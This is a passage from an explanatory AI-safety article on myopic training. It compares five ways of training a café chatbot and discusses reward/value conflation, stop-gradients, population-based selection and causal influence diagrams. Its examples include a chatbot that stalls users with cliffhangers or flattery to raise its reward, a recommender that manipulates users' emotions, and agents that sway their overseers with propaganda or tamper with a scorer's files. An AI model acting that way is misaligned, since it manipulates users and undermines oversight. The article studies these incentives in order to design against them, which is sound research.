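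Even an objective that satisfies the condition on both readings could produce cliffhangers. If developers score a reply only by how closely it matches what a particular salesman wrote, and the salesman liked to use cliffhangers, a good imitator will use them too. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the term *consequence-blindness* for choosing actions without regard to their effects. It warns that consequence-blindness alone doesn't limit behaviour, since a consequence-blind model can still have as its final goal something that other agents pursue as a means.

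### A far-sighted version of every one-step score

Demski's point was that a goal about the future can become a one-step score. Ngo showed that the conversion also runs the other way. Let $M(s,a)$ be any score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Define a new reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The reward $R$ is the score for this action minus the γ-discounted best score available at the next step. When an agent is trained on $R$ with a long horizon and acts as well as possible from the next step onwards, it gets back exactly the amount that was subtracted, so the total value of the action is again $M(s,a)$. The old one-step score is therefore the value function of the new long-horizon reward.

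The café example shows this with γ = 1 and a conversation of two turns. Suppose the best possible score on the second turn is 0.62 after a candid first reply, 0.66 after flattery and 0.80 after a cliffhanger. The cliffhanger leads to the highest score because a user who writes back to ask about the flaw is easy to keep waiting. The second turn is the last, so its reward is its score.

| First reply | One-step score | Best score next turn | New reward, first turn | Total over two turns |
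|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.74 |

Under the new reward, the cliffhanger earns the least reward of any reply on the first turn. A policy with a horizon of two still chooses it to reach the 0.80, which looks like a textbook case of giving up reward now for reward later. Yet version A chooses the same first reply with a horizon of one. With the new reward and a horizon of one, the policy would choose flattery. So an evaluator can tell very little from the horizon alone about which reply the policy will choose, and has to consider the reward as well.

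Ngo used the conversion to argue that one-step training is not inherently safer, but Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed this. The algebra alone can't settle the disagreement, because it works for any score. The formula would produce a matching long-horizon reward even if you scored replies by how often they contain the letter "e" or assigned each possible reply a random number. A matching reward therefore doesn't show that a policy is trying to influence the future. The developers fitted Version A's score to return visits, so it concerns the future regardless of the conversion.

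The two forms of training are also equivalent only in their best policy, and they can behave quite differently before reaching it. Suppose the long-horizon policy hasn't yet learned to follow up a cliffhanger well, and its second reply scores only 0.62. The cliffhanger's total is then 0.56, below the best totals for the other two replies, and training may steer the policy away from the cliffhanger before it discovers the 0.80. The one-step policy doesn't have this problem, because the forecaster has already calculated how much the reply is worth. Ngo accepts that, after a bare conversion like this one, the one-step version would be easier to train.

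One commenter noted that a developer who rewards only outcomes can't always specify the new reward, because it depends on the action as well as on what happens next.

Version A also has a more natural long-horizon counterpart. It gives the policy a reward of 1 if the user returns within 30 days and 0 if not, and counts that reward in full for every reply in the conversation. The value of a reply is then the chance that the user returns, given how the policy will handle the remaining turns. Version A's forecaster estimates nearly the same thing, but it learned from an older chatbot's logs, so it estimates the chance that the user returns if the older chatbot writes the remaining turns. Version A therefore learns the reply that would be best if the older chatbot took over afterward.

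Demski came to agree with part of Ngo's criticism. He thought classifying training by surface features, such as whether it adds up several rewards, wasn't very meaningful. He suggested that a useful notion of myopic training should pick out the kind of optimization in which a small error in the score is unlikely to cause a huge error in the result. Version D is a good reason to take that suggestion seriously.

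### When a forecast gets added up

Version D adds up the scores in the two-turn example, giving 1.22 for the candid reply, 1.32 for flattery and 1.54 for the cliffhanger. The cliffhanger's lead over flattery grows from 0.08 to 0.22, although nothing about the user has changed. Version D lacks the subtraction in Ngo's formula, so it rewards the same prospective return once on each turn.

Longer conversations make this worse. Ten stalling replies that each score 0.74 earn 7.4 in total, while a candid exchange that settles the question in two turns earns 1.22. The user either returns or doesn't, so the outcome the forecasts are meant to predict never exceeds 1.

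Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this kind of mistake in general. They call it *conflating reward with value*: a state gets reward because good things are likely to follow from it, even though nothing good has happened yet. Let $r$ be the true reward for each state. Let $V_*$ be the optimal value of each state, meaning how much more reward than the long-run average an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if

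$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation, so a β of 0.05 means that the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value.

The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Moving takes it to an intermediate state with only a small probability ε on each step, so leaving usually takes a long time. In the intermediate state, every step gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves again, it reaches the goal, receives a large reward $M$, and returns to the common state. If it stays, it keeps receiving −1.

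If the prize is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, which is the worst. But the intermediate state has a high value, about 97 if the common state's value is set to 0, because the prize is only one step away.

If the proxy contains just 5% value, the intermediate state's score rises from −1 to about 3.9, while the prize's score hardly changes. Under this proxy, staying in the intermediate state earns about 3.9 per step, and the round trip earns about 1.02. A long-horizon agent trained on it will therefore stop one step short of the prize and stay there forever, earning the worst possible real reward.

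Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same disastrous result occurs in their example if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. A milder environment, with a smaller prize or a shorter wait, may tolerate slight conflation.

In the same example, including value in the reward ruins the policy of a long-horizon learner but gives an agent with a horizon of one the best possible policy. The one-step agent scores each action by the proxy score of the state it leads to and ignores everything after that. From the intermediate state, moving leads to a score of almost 100 and staying to 3.9, so the agent moves. From the common state, moving offers a chance of 3.9 and staying offers 0, so it moves there too. With the true reward, the one-step agent would never leave the common state because it would first face a penalty of 1, so it needs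 some value in the reward to act well.

This mistake is easy to make even without building a forecaster. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If people see two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure, they will prefer the one in which it gets closer, although both earn zero reward. A standard method for learning rewards from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people instead judge by how promising the end of a clip looks, and each clip is a single step, then with unlimited data the method returns the value function as the reward. In the three-state example with an average wait of 100 steps, a prize of just over 1 is then enough to leave the agent stuck.

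Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. With a reward learned from their transcripts, the AI might be rewarded for each short success. A cured patient provides no more of these, so the AI might keep the patient practising one-minute exercises indefinitely.

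Version D has the two features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous. First, the result that matters, a user with a sound plan and no further questions, can't happen often with the same user. Second, the forecaster rates a user who is about to hear the crucial flaw nearly as highly, and the policy can keep the user at that point for many turns. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, because conversations end and the forecast isn't an exact mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues also say that their proof covers only the three-state example and that their definition is probably too strict for real settings. However, the comparison of 7.4 with 1.22 doesn't depend on the theorem.

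Developers who want a long horizon could instead reward each reply only for the change in the forecast since the previous reply. The rewards over a conversation then add up to the last forecast minus the starting one, however many turns it takes, so stalling for ten turns gives no more reward than stalling for one. A related option is to reward each action by its *advantage*, which is its value minus the value of the best action available. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who show that this leaves the best policies unchanged if the advantages are exact. But a forecaster fitted to another chatbot's logs is an approximation, and when Knox and colleagues used learned approximations, the agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

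## Checking the training signal: which results reach which replies

The horizon is the number of rewards that training adds up for each reply, but it doesn't show what information those rewards are based on. The test of the training signal traces that information. After reading a reply, a user may come back, get bored or cancel. An evaluator checks whether any of these results can change the policy and, if so, which replies they make more likely.

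### An open channel and a closed one

Scott Garrabrant's name for myopia, "stop-gradients", fits this test best. A *gradient* is the set of small changes to a model's parameters that would raise its score fastest. Parameters often affect the score by several paths, and a programmer can have the software calculate the gradient along one path while treating the others as fixed. The other paths still affect the score, but training doesn't adjust the model to exploit them.

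Demski's example in *Partial Agency* is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver's habit of going straight affects both the current round and how often opponents who know the habit will swerve. Training on single rounds adjusts the driver only for the effect within the round, so the driver swerves too often and misses wins that a reputation for going straight would have brought. Similarly, each cliffhanger from the café chatbot affects the user who reads it, and a habit of writing them gives the chatbot a reputation that affects what every user expects on opening the app.

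Demski applies the same idea to a predictor trained on one question at a time. Suppose a slightly wrong answer to question 5 would make question 9 much easier. The lost accuracy on question 5 weakens whatever part of the network produced the wrong answer. The gain on question 9 strengthens the parts that were active on question 9, but no credit passes back to the part that made the question easier.

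The manipulation could still survive by luck if the same part of the network did both jobs. Demski considers this fragile because other parts, which he calls parasites, can learn to give the easy answer and take a share of the reward without taking the loss on question 5. Long-horizon reinforcement learning avoids the problem by explicitly crediting earlier actions with later rewards.

His argument assumes a network of many competing parts. If a single planning process inside the network produces all the answers, it gets all the credit, and no parasites can undercut it. Such a planner could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

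### How far ahead the gradient reaches

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expresses this idea as a period of time, the *incentivized episode*, which is roughly the time after an action during which consequences can still affect the gradients. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. Nothing that happens in the eleventh minute changes any update, so the model loses no reward by ignoring that minute.

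The model may still learn a goal that extends beyond ten minutes. "Collect as many coins as possible, forever" could earn the same reward as the ten-minute goal, and training might produce it because it is simpler.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that the incentivized episode matches what the developers call an episode, such as one conversation. But the incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts six months, no update can respond to consequences that come more than six months after an action.

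For version A, which trains on stored conversations, this period contains no user behaviour. Carlsmith discusses a very similar case, in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the policy with the highest reward may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. He finds it natural to say that training then pushes the model towards that goal. He still counts the goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the later profit itself does not affect any gradient, and he admits that a precise definition is tricky.

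### When the two kinds of update are equal

To compare the two gradients, consider a conversation with $T$ replies. Let $s_t$ be the conversation before reply $t$, let $a_t$ be the reply, and let $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that reply more likely. Training multiplies this term by the credit given to the reply and averages over many conversations.

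In one-step training on a forecast $F$, the credit is the reply's own forecast reward:

$$g_{\text{one}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

In long-horizon training on real rewards, with nothing discounted, the credit is everything from that reply onwards:

$$g_{\text{long}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

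For the café chatbot, every real reward is 0 except the last, which is 1 if the user returns within 30 days.

Now take all the conversations in which the policy reached a particular situation and wrote a particular reply. The gradient term is identical in all of them, and only the later rewards differ. Replacing those rewards with their average therefore leaves $g_{\text{long}}$ unchanged. That average is the reply's value under the current policy, written $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so

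$$g_{\text{long}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The two gradients are equal if the forecast $F$ equals $Q^\pi$ and both averages run over the situations that the current policy meets. Ngo's conversion changed the reward to make the best policies match, but here the updates match too. An evaluator who saw only the average updates could not tell which kind of training produced them.

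The forecast only has to get the differences between replies right. Adding the same amount to the forecast for every possible reply in a situation changes nothing, because the probabilities of the replies must still sum to 1.

Suppose a conversation has one reply, chosen from the three replies to the business plan. The policy has an adjustable score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, which all start at one third. The update to an option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With the forecast as the reward, the cliffhanger's update is ⅓ × (0.74 − 0.667), or about +0.024.

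| Reply | Update from the forecast | Update from real return rates |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Flattering | −0.002 | −0.018 |
| Cliffhanger | +0.024 | +0.029 |

Long-horizon training that waits 30 days for each user would produce the values in the right-hand column on average. A perfect forecaster would produce them immediately and with less noise, since any one user either returns or doesn't. The forecaster in the example makes errors that double the push against candour and cut the push against flattery to an eighth, but the policy moves towards the cliffhanger in both columns.

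### After the policy has moved

The equality holds only for the policy whose values the forecaster has learned. Suppose version A's developers correct the forecaster so that it predicts the older chatbot's real return rates. After a candid first reply, users tend to ask how they could lower the rent. The older chatbot answered this well one time in ten. A good answer brings back 80% of users and a poor one 60%, which averages to the 62% in the original table.

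The forecaster also scores second replies, so the policy soon learns to answer the rent question well every time. A candid first reply then has a true value of 0.80. If the cliffhanger is worth only 0.76 even with the best possible follow-up, long-horizon training would start moving the policy towards the candid reply. Version A's frozen forecaster still gives the candid reply 0.62 and the cliffhanger 0.74, so version A keeps moving the policy towards the cliffhanger.

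Version A has still improved on the older chatbot, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that explains why. Suppose that in every situation a new policy's replies score at least as well, on average, as the old policy's replies, judged by the old policy's true values. Then the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation. To see why, let the new policy write only the first reply and the old one write the rest. By assumption, the result is no worse. The same holds each time the new policy takes over one more reply, so the value never falls. One-step training on an accurate forecast is therefore one step of long-horizon improvement, although the resulting policy may still be much worse than the best one.

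Taking many steps against the same forecaster is riskier. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated improvement can quickly push a policy towards replies unlike any in the original data, and forecasts for such replies are less reliable. They recommend releasing the improved policy, logging its conversations, fitting a new forecaster and training again. They describe this cycle, which is essentially version C, as the common pattern in production.

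The researchers tested the cycle on six negotiation games, including selling an item on Craigslist and dividing up a set of books, hats and balls. A seven-billion-parameter language model negotiated with a fixed copy of the starting model. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations. The researchers fitted a forecaster to the results, then trained the model on single replies, using the forecast as the reward. For comparison, they applied the same training method to each turn separately, with a discount factor of zero and no forecast of the final deal.

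On new scenarios, training on the forecast did better in five of the six games. Scores combined the quality of the deal with the speed of reaching it. They were 0.70 against 0.58 in the game with the books and hats, and 0.35 against 0.28 in a job negotiation. In the remaining game, about camping supplies, training on the forecast scored 0.45 against 0.46. The model learned to ask about the other side's priorities and, in some games, to trade things it valued less for things it valued more. Asking about priorities brings no reward on the turn when the model asks, so the forecast must have credited the question with its later benefit, which let one-step updates teach a strategy that takes several turns.

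The equality also depends on where the training conversations come from. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes a common shortcut, which is to take logged conversations, treat everything before the last turn as given, and train the model only on the last reply. The model is then trained on situations that someone else's replies created. Version A has this problem because its stored conversations include few users who have just read a cliffhanger, so the policy learns to write cliffhangers but gets little training in following them up.

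### Two stages from a user to a reply

Real outcomes do reach version A, but they take a detour:

1. Users of the older chatbot come back or stay away, and the developers adjust the forecaster until its predictions fit what those users did.
2. The developers freeze the forecaster, and its scores adjust the policy.

Version A uses this route once. Every user who influenced its rewards had returned or left before the policy wrote its first reply. Those users' long-run experience therefore shapes the policy, but the long-run effects of its own replies do not.

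Version C reopens the route from results to replies with each monthly refit. If users tire of cliffhangers and the real return rate after a cliffhanger drops to 0.58, the next refit ranks candour first at 0.62, ahead of flattery at 0.60. January's results therefore reach later replies of the same kind, but not the January replies that caused them.

This correction can be very slow. If the policy still wrote all three replies equally often, the new updates would be about +0.007 for candour, 0 for flattery and −0.007 for the cliffhanger. But if it now writes cliffhangers 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, candour's score rises by less than 0.001 per update, because the policy rarely writes candid replies. The forecaster also has very little recent data on them. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the replies during data collection, for instance by giving the model random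 instructions about tone, length and emoji. The developers would then have to correct for the difference between the logged replies and the policy's normal behaviour.

Demski's argument still applies from one month to the next. Suppose January's cliffhangers drive away impatient users, and the people who stay come back more often whatever the chatbot writes. The new forecaster adds 0.05 to every reply's score. This changes none of the updates, because each one depends on how far a reply's score is from the average. January's cliffhangers also get no credit for February's higher scores. Version C learns how a reply affects a user's return over the next 30 days, but its gradients don't directly reward it for shifting the user base toward people who are easy to please.

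Version B directly rewards each reply for the user's behaviour in the following week, which later replies can also affect. If a good answer on Tuesday brings the user back on Wednesday, that return also counts toward the reward for Monday's reply. So training can reinforce Monday's reply for leading to a successful conversation on Tuesday, even though the code uses a horizon of one.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of leak as a design choice. Its method keeps the immediate reward but replaces the expected value of what follows with an overseer's approval of the action. If the approval equaled that value, the method would have the same aim as ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper therefore advises against approval that depends on observing the action's consequences.

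Their paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Near the safe end, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be. Further along, the overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market, or runs a simulation. At the far end, the overseer waits to see what happens in the real world and gives the final reward as feedback. The paper calls this option "Recreating RL" because it has no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

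Version A's forecaster is closest to a delegated prediction. Version C resembles version A for a month at a time, but each refit incorporates real consequences. Version B is much closer to rewarding real consequences directly, and if its developers waited 30 days instead of a week, the forecaster would have nothing left to predict.

### Selection outside the gradient

In version E, the 90-day results arrive after the last update. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether selecting among trained systems can bring back the long-horizon behaviour that one-step training leaves out. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender becomes more accurate by driving away the readers it predicts poorly. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the system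 learns as though the incentive weren't there.

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5, but defecting always earns more on the current step. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with a simple policy gradient and a discount factor of zero, so it was meant to defect, and it almost always did.

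They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At fixed intervals, measured in steps, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners' own updates still had a discount factor of zero. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate. In a companion test, a predictor similarly learned to give a worse answer to one question because this made another quantity easier to predict on the next step.

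The procedure scored each learner only on its last step before selection, and cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. The obvious explanation, that selection takes more steps into account than the gradient does, therefore doesn't fit well. Krueger and colleagues think a correlation explains the single-step case. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

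Suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, the best score in the group, and the procedure copies it. On the next step, its earlier defection reduces its score to −0.5, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0. The copy also earns −0.5 one step later.

Demski's parasites can't exploit this kind of selection because it copies the whole policy, so the policy that makes a sacrifice also gets the benefit. With a gradient, particular parts of the network are credited for a particular reward, so one part can benefit from another part's sacrifice.

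The researchers ran two further experiments to separate looking ahead from correlation. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which shows that looking further ahead can be enough to produce it. In the second, they removed the outer loop and trained single agents by *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was still zero, yet 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had set the initial previous move to cooperation and given each agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

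Version C may have the same problem as the Q-learning agent. That agent couldn't observe its previous move, so its estimates credited cooperation with some of the benefit of earlier cooperation. Version C's forecaster reads only the current conversation. If the policy is usually candid, many of its users will have learned to trust it in earlier conversations, and the refitted forecaster may credit the current candid reply with the effects of that trust. If the policy often stalls, the forecaster could likewise predict worse outcomes for a stalling reply because of earlier stalling. Effects older than the 30-day window could then still reach the policy.

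Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article raises interest in its topic and affects whether similar readers keep using the service. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%. They built the effects of showing articles into the simulation, so it doesn't show how strong those effects are in a real service.

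The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its sacrifice. This brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, although small populations with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't help in the news simulation. It would also defeat the purpose of version E, because if every user met a different checkpoint each day, the developers couldn't tell which one had kept the user for 90 days.

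There seems to have been little replication since 2020. Hubinger wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but no one seems to have published a version with language models trained on forecasts. In the comments under *Open Problems with Myopia*, he cites the experiments as evidence that myopia is hard to produce through incentives on behaviour alone.

Researchers now use the outer loop on language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight models on puzzles, mathematics and tool use, and periodically replaced models that had fallen far behind with copies of stronger ones. On all four benchmarks, this beat eight independent training runs with the same computing budget. The study didn't test for myopia. Its selection score came from a fixed set of validation tasks, which a model can't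 make easier by its earlier behaviour. A score based on real users would be different, because users' later behaviour partly depends on what the model has already done to them.

Version E selects only once, so the pressure is weaker than in Krueger's experiments. Choosing one of eight checkpoints gives at most three bits of information, and Carlsmith also thinks outer loops may push much less strongly than gradients. The choice can still change the product. Suppose three checkpoints write cliffhangers 40%, 70% and 99% of the time and keep 41%, 43% and 37% of their users for 90 days. The developers release the second because it keeps the most users, although the third has the highest forecast reward. With 1,000 users in each group, the two-point gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, but the six-point gap between the last two probably isn't.

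If the developers then resume training from the winner and repeat the comparison every quarter, they are running a slow form of population-based training, which requires no special software. A team also selects on long-term results if it looks at retention figures before choosing the settings for its next run.

The five versions therefore get these verdicts:

| Version | Real results that can reach the policy | Myopic by this test? |
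|---|---|---|
| A | Returns by the older chatbot's users, through one fitting of the forecaster | Yes, towards the results of its own replies |
| B | The user's behaviour in the week after the reply, directly | No |
| C | Returns by the policy's own users, through each refit | Yes between refits, but no over several months |
| D | The rest of the conversation, through the summed forecasts | No |
| E | 90-day retention, through the choice of checkpoint | Yes for the training run, but no for the process that produces the released model |

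The "yes" for Version A applies only to where its information comes from. With an accurate forecaster, its first update would still be the same as in long-horizon training. The "yes" also holds only while the developers don't change the forecaster or the choice of checkpoint.

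## Checking causal influence: what the policy gains by changing

The results of version A's own replies never affect its training, but a policy might still gain something by changing people. The test of causal influence checks whether it does.

### Drawing the decision

The usual tool is a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and arrows into it show what the agent can observe. Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent is supposed to maximize. Chance nodes stand for everything else that can vary.

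*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the students' test results, which the lecturer wants to improve. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't affect illness. The lecturer therefore has a control incentive over attendance and test results, but not over illness.

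Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the now standard definition. To apply it, imagine splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected reward, there is a control incentive over $X$. In symbols, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

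where $\pi^*$ is a best possible policy, $o$ is what it observes, $U$ is the total reward, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had under some other decision $d$. For every best policy, the inequality has to hold for at least one observation and one alternative decision. The full name is *instrumental control incentive*, because the agent gains by using $X$ as a means.

An evaluator rarely needs the formula, because the drawing gives a simpler test. A control incentive over a variable is possible if and only if you can follow the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. Even with such a path, the incentive may be absent or tiny, since the drawing doesn't show how strong an effect is.

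### Versions A and B

In the diagram for version A, an arrow runs from the conversation so far to the reply, and arrows run from both to the forecast reward, which is the only utility node. Another arrow runs from the behaviour of the older chatbot's users to the forecaster, and one from the forecaster to the reward. If a real user reads the reply, it also affects the user's state of mind and, through that, whether the user actually returns, but no arrow leads from the actual return to the reward.

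If the conversation and the cliffhanger stay the same but the user never comes back, the reward is still 0.74. Version A therefore has no control incentive over whether the user actually returns.

The older users' behaviour affects the reward, and the policy would score higher if the old records were more favourable to its replies, but no reply written today can change those records. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, compare this to a man watering his lawn who would benefit from controlling the weather. His sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, so he has no control incentive over it.

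In version B, the reply affects the user's following week, which affects the reward. The cliffhanger gets an average reward of 0.74. If we keep the cliffhanger but let the week go as it would have gone after a candid reply, the average drops to 0.62, the same as for the candid reply. Version B therefore has a control incentive over the week. In version A, the same substitution does not change the average reward.

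Version B gives the policy no incentive to influence what users do after the seventh day. If a user stays away for seven days, the reply earns 0.35 whether or not the user returns on day 20.

### The general result for one-step training

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for MONA, their method that combines one-step optimization with an overseer's approval. Let action $i$ lead to a state $s_i$, which determines an immediate reward $r_i^I$ and an approval $r_i^A$. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the agent's incentives when it takes action $i$:

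- A MONA agent has control incentives over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but over no later state or reward.
- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over $s_i$ and every later state, and over the current reward and every later one.

The proof applies the path criterion. An action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each of these states leads to a reward that counts toward the action's evaluation, so every state lies on a path to a utility node. In MONA, the later rewards don't count toward the action's evaluation, and no later state has an arrow back to the current approval.

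The last of these conditions is an assumption about how the approval comes about. Version B also has a horizon of one, but it violates this condition because its reward depends on the user's following week, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Version A satisfies the condition and corresponds to a MONA agent with no immediate reward, whose approval is the forecast.

The theorem doesn't rule out manipulation within a single step. When the reward is a thumbs-up, the reply affects the user's mood, which in turn affects whether they click. A one-step policy therefore has a control incentive over that mood, and flattery is an effective way to change it.

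A MONA agent also keeps an incentive to influence whoever or whatever approves its actions. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme case of an agent that would gain by altering its overseer's brain chemistry. A natural remedy is *decoupling*, in which the overseer judges the action from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. But the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it, and learning anything changes a person's state of mind. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo about an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer can't judge the novel's effects well without reading the propaganda, but may be persuaded by it in the process.

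Version A's forecaster is frozen, so replies cannot gradually bias it in the policy's favor. However, the forecaster takes the reply as input, so the policy gains from any wording that makes the score too high. An agent with access to the company's computers might also be able to influence the score through the forecaster's files. The evaluator should draw that path if it exists, since a horizon of one does not remove it.

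### Versions C, D and E

For a January reply in version C, the diagram is the same as in version A. The refit makes February's rewards depend on January's returns, but February's rewards don't count for the January reply, so that reply has no control incentive over return.

A diagram of a single decision leaves out the effect of continued training here. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss the same problem in *actor-critic* training, where one model, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, and a diagram of one action shows no path from the resulting state of the world to that score. But the critic keeps learning to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world. Version C has the same structure, with an actor and a critic that take turns once a month.

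According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the single-decision criterion is safe to use when no other mechanism adapts to the change you are considering. Version C does not meet this condition, because the forecaster adapts at every refit.

The evaluator could instead treat the whole policy, over several months, as one decision. The diagram then has a path from the policy through January's returns and February's forecaster to February's rewards, and a control incentive over return appears. But the evaluator can no longer tell which reply the incentive belongs to, and the diagram assumes that something maximizes total reward over all the months, which version C's updates don't do. No single reply has the incentive, but repeated refitting can produce some of the same behaviour.

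In version D, the first reply affects what the user writes next, which affects the later forecasts, and all of these count toward the first reply's total. In the two-turn example, the cliffhanger's total was 0.74 + 0.80 = 1.54. Suppose that the best score on the second turn depends only on the user's message. If the user answered the cliffhanger the way users answer a candid reply, the total would drop to 0.74 + 0.62 = 1.36. Version D therefore has a control incentive over the user's next message and the curiosity behind it. It has no control incentive over what the user does after the conversation ends.

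If version D's developers train it with a simulated user, it has an incentive to influence the simulated user's message. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a simulator has no incentive to use any feature of the real world that the simulator leaves out. A trick that works on real people but not on the simulated user would bring no reward.

In version E, the diagram for a single reply is the same as in version A, because the 90-day retention figures affect only which checkpoint the developers release. In a second diagram, with the developers' choice as the decision and retention as the utility, users' behaviour does lie on the path between them. The developers therefore have an incentive to change users' behaviour. They act on it by choosing among policies, so the released policy may be the one that changes users most effectively.

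| Version | Control incentive of a single reply over the user | Slower path that the single-decision diagram leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None after the forecaster is fitted |
| B | Over the following week | None |
| C | None | Returns affect the refitted forecaster, then later rewards |
| D | Over the user's later messages in the conversation | None |
| E | None | Retention affects which checkpoint is released |

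### Replacing the user with a model of the user

Researchers have used these diagrams to design systems without unwanted incentives. In the main example in *Agent Incentives*, a recommender chooses posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the recommender has a control incentive over those opinions. For instance, it might make a user more emotional because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

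The proposed redesign fits a model of the user's original opinions, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. The posts may still change the real user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the control incentive is gone. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

Version A's diagram has the same shape, but the two models predict different things. The recommender's model is supposed to predict clicks by a user whose opinions the posts haven't changed. Carey and colleagues therefore suggest fitting it to data from users who each saw only one post, or assuming that one post has no effect on clicks on the next. Otherwise the model could learn that certain posts make people easier to please later, and the predicted clicks would reward the recommender for showing those posts.

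The café forecaster predicts what users do after the reply has affected them. A cliffhanger scores 0.74 partly because of the curiosity it creates. Freezing the forecaster removes the path through the real user, but the reward still includes the influence that the forecaster learned from earlier users. The path criterion classifies both designs the same way, so the evaluator has to check what the model was fitted to predict.

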